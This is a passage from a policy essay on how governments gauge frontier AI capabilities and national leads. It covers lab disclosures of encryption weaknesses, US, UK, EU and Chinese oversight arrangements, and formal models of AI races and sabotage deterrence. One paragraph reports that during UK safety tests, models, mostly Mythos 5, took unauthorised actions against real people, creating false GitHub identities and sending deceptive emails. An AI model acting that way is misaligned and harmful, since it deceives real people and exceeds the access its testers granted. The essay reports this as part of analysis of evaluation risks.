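Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the guesses that followed. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main methods of web encryption were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used method, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers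 use even for attacks that nobody can yet carry out in practice.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, already knew of the weaknesses. The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from Washington, confirmed that the discovery was new. That is some evidence that the NSA did not know, although an intelligence agency that had been secretly using such a flaw would be unlikely to admit it. Even if the NSA did know, it learned from the companies that their models could find the weaknesses, which is what matters for measuring AI.

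A government that receives reports from several companies can also compare them. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they both found it within months of each other, a Chinese laboratory with a somewhat weaker model might soon be able to find it too. The NSA presumably knows whether they did, but neither company could have known until the agency or the other company shared its findings.

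### What Washington can see

The longest-running arrangement is CAISI's voluntary testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models available to the government before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, and many of the other leading companies later agreed to do the same.

President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI's cyber abilities, and then to design a framework under which developers can ask whether an unreleased model is covered. The director of the NSA decides, and if the model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI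 Oversight* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required licensing anyway without a suitable existing law or a new one from Congress.

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, which were already on sale. They were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

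The legal basis was weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department's theory appeared to depend on foreigners' potential access to outputs that did not yet exist, and the department's own export bureau has said such access does not count. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

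A government can stop a model without knowing how capable it is. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government apparently acted because Amazon reported that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. If so, it was again relying on what a company had told it, in this case about another company's product. Later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

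The administration finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described its contents based on other reports and people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said that neither condition was clearly defined. Officials told companies to submit models that were as close as possible to launch, rather than early versions.

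That makes the review a realistic test of what customers will get. It also means that officials may first see a model after its developer has used it for months, so the review reveals little about a company's internal lead. The company's staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model during the review, which might discourage a company from submitting one it needs for research.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan notes that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The omission matters less for measurement than it seems, because officials can test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

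The government may know more than these arrangements suggest. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, but gives no names or numbers. The same article calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. That seems overstated given CAISI's published evaluations, although CAISI may well lack the code-breakers needed to judge a discovery in cryptography.

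### London, Brussels and Beijing

UK AISI relies on agreements with developers for access to their models, but that access is unusually deep. In July, before its December tests of OpenAI's models, it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important cyber safeguards turned off. This shows more of what a model can do than testing the public version would. But most of the capability UK AISI measures this way is American. Even Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known laboratory, belongs to an American company. If the US government again barred foreigners from using a model, the institute could lose access to it unless it received an exemption.

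The European Union has more formal power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses a request from CAISI faces no such penalty. But the EU's powers over purely internal models are untested, and the Commission also needs experts who can run the evaluations.

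Much less is known about what Beijing can see, though its legal powers are broad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment, and inspectors can ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms. But the 2023 rules are largely about controlling what chatbots tell people, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. Officials could therefore be unaware that a developer's best internal model exists, even if they have the legal right to ask about it.

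American officials often assume that China has stronger AI than it shows. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said of Chinese AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). Kuiken could be right, but American analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet missiles in 1957. An investigation by the intelligence firm Strider and a Washington think tank found that an undersea data centre off Hainan was running assistants based on DeepSeek's models (The Washington Times, 2025). The investigators wrote that important participants in the project had ties to the Chinese military and government. Since DeepSeek publishes its models, this does not show that the state has access to unreleased ones.

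### Four to six months ahead

Governments that rely on companies also depend on how well those companies know their rivals. In 2024, before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told senior US officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. Mulligan described the briefing at a conference in June 2025. The Washington Times reported that DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months after the briefing.

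OpenAI's estimate of the time was therefore about right, but Mulligan said that it had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to reproduce its breakthrough. The officials cared most about who would catch up, and OpenAI had no special knowledge of DeepSeek's plans. R1 also did not close the whole gap, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3.

Soon after R1's release, White House adviser David Sacks estimated the American lead at three to six months in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He said R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. Anyone with the two release dates and some test results could have made the same estimate.

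OpenAI's estimate seems to have been honest, but companies can gain from making a lead look larger or smaller than it is. A large lead attracts investors, customers and staff. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber features. The announcement warned governments of a danger and also signalled to investors that the product was exceptionally powerful. UK AISI's December results supported the "critical" rating.

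A company may instead stress how close its rivals are when it wants something from the government. At the Aspen forum, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic called for more electricity for AI, export controls on China and faster adoption by the armed forces. There are good public arguments for all three measures, but the measures would also help Anthropic. A company that says its lead is narrow can argue that it needs such help urgently, or that new rules would let China overtake it.

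Companies can also have reasons to reveal as little as possible. Disclosure may help rivals, and since June 2026 a company that reports a dangerous ability has also had to consider that the government might delay or withdraw its product. A voluntary system works badly if honest reporting harms the companies that do it. In the cryptography case, the companies reported their findings anyway and apparently gave up months of research as a result, which is evidence of their good faith.

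Officials can partly correct for these incentives by comparing what a company tells different audiences. Companies risk lawsuits and penalties if they mislead investors, so a securities filing may be more reliable than a briefing. If a company tells investors that it is far ahead and tells Congress that China has almost caught up, officials can ask for the data behind both claims.

### Is a company's model a national capability?

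A government can know how good a company's model is without being able to use it. In 2026 the US government was better at stopping companies than at directing them. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and companies reportedly stopped their cryptography research at its request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to take charge of decisions about code-breaking research, though he also called encryption something of a special case.

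The Pentagon had much less success when it wanted to use a model on its own terms. In February it demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. The government had not obtained the uses it wanted, and it had chosen to give up one of the country's best models.

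The loss was limited because other American companies had strong models, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. A government can count only on the best model whose owner will supply it on acceptable terms. Losing one supplier does little harm if the leading companies are only weeks apart, but it would do far more if that supplier were well ahead of the others.

In a war, the government might try to compel a company, perhaps under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president give military orders priority over civilian ones. Officials have threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The act might secure access to an existing model, but it would be much less useful for making reluctant researchers build the next one, since they could resign.

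Which models a government should count depends on why it is counting. For its own military plans, it should count only the models it can use now. When it estimates a threat, it should also count the models its rival could obtain in a crisis. Beijing, for example, would be unwise to ignore Claude just because Anthropic once refused the Pentagon's terms. A published model such as GLM-5.3 is evidence of what Chinese developers can build, but it gives China no exclusive advantage because the American government can download it too.

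### Reports, resident evaluators and government staff

The simplest remedy would be to require every frontier developer to report a few facts in confidence, such as when staff first used each new model and how it performed on a common set of tests. Officials could then estimate each company's internal lead. Existing state laws do not require such reports. Reporting would take companies little effort, but officials would still have to trust the figures unless they could run some of the tests themselves.

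Evaluators working inside the companies could check them. Covering five companies all year with teams the size of METR's at Anthropic (about two and a half full-time people) would take 12 or 13 evaluators. At a generous $500,000 each, they would cost about $6 million a year. Computing and security would add to that, but a government could easily afford it.

Finding the people would be harder, because AI companies want to hire them too. Fist suggested putting a team in NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which has flexible hiring rules and relatively high pay. More staff would help with every other remedy, since a government can't make much use of reports or access without people who have the expertise to use them.

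Leaks are a more serious objection. Each person who learns how a company improved its model or found a weakness in encryption is another target for foreign spies. According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. It is also considering a right to see important findings first, which would make the government less dependent on companies' goodwill. Clearances might keep secrets safer, but fewer people could do or check the work. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and Washington's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed. Courts might also treat limits on publishing such research as limits on free speech.

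Testing powerful models is itself risky. During the July tests, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and it has since begun building tighter controls.

Another worry is capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to oversee them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the testing framework and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), though a White House official said many more companies were involved. Nolan found that smaller developers feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. Experts also move between government and the companies, as Chhabra did when he left a job coordinating technology policy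 at the National Security Council and later joined Anthropic. Such people understand both sides, but an official who hopes for a job at a company may be slow to challenge it.

The opposite danger is that a government could use its access to reward friendly companies and punish others. The James Madison Institute warns that any checkpoint for new models will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Transformer noted that Washington's bad relations with Anthropic made the motive for the June withdrawal hard to judge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing so that the public can see and question it. The NSA is better placed to protect secrets and assess code-breaking, but outsiders can hardly check whether it treats companies fairly. A civilian agency could run the routine tests and call on the NSA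 for findings in areas such as cryptography.

Under a more modest proposal, which the institute attributes to the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, companies would give CAISI access to models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would give officials time to prepare for a dangerous ability. But like the 30-day review, it would miss a model that a company kept for its own researchers.

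## What does uncertainty about the lead do to a race?

A government has to act on its estimate of a rival's AI capability, and it may see a breakthrough that isn't there (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative).

Overestimating a rival's capability can start a race or speed one up. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get there first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. In the "missile gap", the United States wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. When American officials discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States went on to build more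 than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistaken estimate can't have been the only reason for the build-up.

Underestimating a rival leaves a government unprepared. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority when Sputnik went up, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington in 2025. Neither surprise was a disaster. The first American satellite followed Sputnik within four months, and American developers stayed ahead of DeepSeek.

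Some strategists fear missing a breakthrough in AI because a state with much better AI might disable its rivals' weapons before they could respond. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the research institute RAND. He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make an attacker confident of destroying a well-protected nuclear force in one strike, since the defender can hide and move its missiles and nobody can rehearse the attack. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country could survive being slow to notice a breakthrough.

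Leaders may not believe it, though. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that the risk of attack depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do.

A simple calculation shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. An intelligence agency raises the alarm in 90% of the years when this is true and in 10% of the years when it is not. In 1,000 such years it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm has about a 32% chance of being right. Let A be the cost of a needless attack and L the cost of missing a real breakthrough, and assume that attacking a real one always works and costs nothing. Attacking then has the lower expected cost if the probability p that the breakthrough is real satisfies

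p > A / (A + L).

If attacking on a false alarm is as bad as missing a breakthrough, the government should attack only when an alarm is more than 50% likely to be true, so it should wait if the alarm is twice as likely to be false as true. If its leaders think that missing a breakthrough is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and they would attack on the same alarm. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but leaders who believe it may also be more likely to attack.

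### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that depends on states watching each other's progress. They expect that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would use cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear powers' mutual assured destruction.

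A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to strike before its rival's AI project succeeds, so it needs to know how far the rival has got. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, as the main trigger for a strike. They also recommend that states discuss their red lines, agree on steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to verify what happens in each other's data centres.

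Jason Ross Arnold set out the main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Outsiders can most easily track chips and data centres, but these don't reliably show progress made through better algorithms. Washington might mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips for a sprint towards superintelligence when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud service. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to confirm it in time. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal it, so monitoring could cause a crisis. Each side would also have a reason to plant false evidence that its progress was slow.

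These problems make each other worse. A state that expects its rival to attack on weak evidence has a reason to attack first.

Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no unmistakable event like a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. In their view, MAIM at least gives states a reason to talk and to accept inspections. They cite projections that recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that the US might answer a destructive enough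 cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is.

Their main point is fair, since a frightened government might attack whether or not the policy had a name. The cyber example is less convincing. If an attack shut down the American power grid, everyone would know it had happened, and only Washington's response would be in doubt. Under MAIM, a government might not know whether the triggering event had happened.

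The proposed trigger also looks hard to observe. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. Fully autonomous research might be easier to recognise than a change of pace, at least from inside a company, but a foreign intelligence agency would have to recognise it from outside.

Protecting AI projects could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which gives deterrence qualified support, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. But China may not want to sabotage American projects. Mueller points out that Beijing might be content to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal the results and put them to better use.

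### What happens when rivals know more?

Two mathematical models suggest that better measurement sometimes makes a race more dangerous. Both concern accidents rather than war, and both assume that a developer can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Some evidence supports this assumption. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND collection that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new AI model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Part of that change may reflect better testing procedures.

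*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

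Take two teams, and suppose first that neither knows even its own capability. Each has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1/2, so s = µ / 2e (or 1, if that is lower).

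If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the greatest risks, because they need to cut corners to have a chance of winning.

If both capabilities are known, the leader's precautions depend on the gap Δ between them. When the leader takes precautions s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to try if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e.

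Suppose e = 1, µ = 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes precautions of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's precautions fall to 0.3, the gap between the teams, and the risk rises to 70%. For teams at 1.2 and 0.2, knowing both capabilities instead cuts the risk from 40% to zero, because the follower is too far behind to catch up.

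The table gives the average risk over all possible pairs.

| Hostility (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Neither team knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Full knowledge is most dangerous in three of them, but slightly safer than private knowledge when hostility is low and capability matters less.

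### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a more realistic assumption, that the weaker performer sometimes gets lucky. If two states' performance (capability minus precautions) is k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

σ(m(k₁ − k₂)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that CAISI uses to score models. The number m is the race's "decisiveness". With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

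Rivals who can see each other's capabilities stay fairly careful when luck matters a great deal, because cutting corners barely improves their chances, but if luck matters little and they are close, both cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulated example, which assumes high hostility, open information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that (luck matters less as m rises). At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. In this model too, a state's ignorance of its own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

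Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each receives less of the benefit of its own caution.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with three historical cases. The missile gap combined secrecy with a large real gap and led to a dangerous build-up. Sputnik revealed the relative positions of two close rivals, and the space race followed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it rather than to test it. The missile race fits only loosely, because its main danger was the number of weapons rather than careless development.

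### Which case fits AI in 2026?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high when developers are improving a known technology. In 2023 they warned against hype about rapid progress, noting that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That warning is now out of date, as developers are improving their models quickly by scaling up methods they already understand. This suggests a fairly decisive race, but nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI.

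Whether two countries count as close depends on how much time a developer could save by skipping precautions. Suppose that complete safety would take an extra 12 months and that hostility is at its maximum. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 12 months or more, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero. In the earlier illustration of unreleased models, the true American lead was between six and 14 months, so the risk could be anywhere from zero to 50%. If complete safety took only three extra months, the risk would be zero even with a six-month lead.

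### A government unsure of its own position

A government has good reasons to find out how good its own country's AI is, even though both models, taken literally, imply that it should avoid doing so.

In the models, teams without information assume they have an even chance, and each knows its rival is equally uninformed. A real government that lacks information may instead assume it is behind, and underestimating its own capability can be as dangerous as overestimating a rival's. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with e = 1, a team that knows its capability is 1.5 takes precautions of 0.75. If it wrongly believes its capability is 0.5, it takes precautions of 0.25, and the risk of disaster if it wins rises from 25% to 75%.

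Both models also treat each country as a single player, but in practice companies make most decisions about safety. Companies know their own unreleased AI systems and can read published tests of their rivals' systems, and they would still know this if officials were kept ignorant. The government would just be unable to tell them that they could slow down without falling behind. Both models assume that precautions only slow developers down, but tests of a country's own systems can reveal faults that developers then fix, which makes the systems safer without involving any rival.

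Neither model includes preventive attack, so neither can show whether better information makes war less likely. In both models, teams cannot lie about their capabilities, steal from each other or learn from a rival's AI through distillation. They have either exact information or none, whereas real estimates have wide margins of error. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge several gaps, including agreements, espionage and changes in decisiveness over time.

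Uncertainty may even restrain states from attacking. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no country can be confident of winning, partly because officials can't be sure what a rival has stolen or whether their own agencies' claims are reliable. If it became clear who would win, the losing side might take extreme measures. This is a serious reason to doubt that clarity always calms a race, but it depends on leaders recognising how little they know, which they may not do. In 1957, American estimators forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles on very little evidence.

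### Should rivals share their measurements?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues for openness on the grounds that uncertainty about capabilities, rather than the capabilities themselves, is the main cause of miscalculation. Governments could share test results and figures for computing power, without publishing their models, so that each side could follow the other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race in the 1950s by credibly sharing its true missile numbers. That would have meant giving up the advantage of Khrushchev's bluff.

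Shared measurements could also make bargains possible. *The IAEA Solution*, a third formal study, examines pacts in which the weaker country gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries, so both would need to know roughly how large it is before agreeing.

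One argument against sharing is that it could set off the sprint that both models predict between close rivals in a decisive race. A country that learns it is only slightly behind may decide that one reckless push will win. Inspections could also reveal how a company trained its model or where its data centres are vulnerable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that checking one would expose secrets about the other. A country that discloses honestly while its rival hides its best work would be worse off. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could deliberately keep its progress hard to judge, which would make sabotage harder to plan, but they admit that this would be risky.

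Sharing test scores would reveal less than allowing inspections. Two governments could agree on a private set of tasks, have a neutral laboratory run them and exchange only the results, without revealing how anyone trained a model. But a score can only prove that a country has a model at least that good, not that it has nothing better. Shared scores could therefore correct a rival that underestimates a country, but they would do little to reassure one that fears a hidden breakthrough. American analysts couldn't rule out a large hidden Soviet missile force until satellites had photographed enough of the likely sites. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those photographs would be access to companies' internal records and computers, which opponents of sharing want to protect.

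The two governments would also start with different knowledge of each other's models. Beijing can already read CAISI's and METR's reports on American models, while Washington can download China's open-weight models but knows little about its unreleased ones. Either side would learn little from an exchange unless it covered unreleased models, which both have the most reason to hide.

A government can also prepare for being wrong about the lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In the earlier calculation, resilience lowers L,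 the harm from missing a breakthrough. If leaders came to see missing a breakthrough and attacking over a false alarm as equally bad, a 32% chance that the alarm was right would no longer justify an attack.
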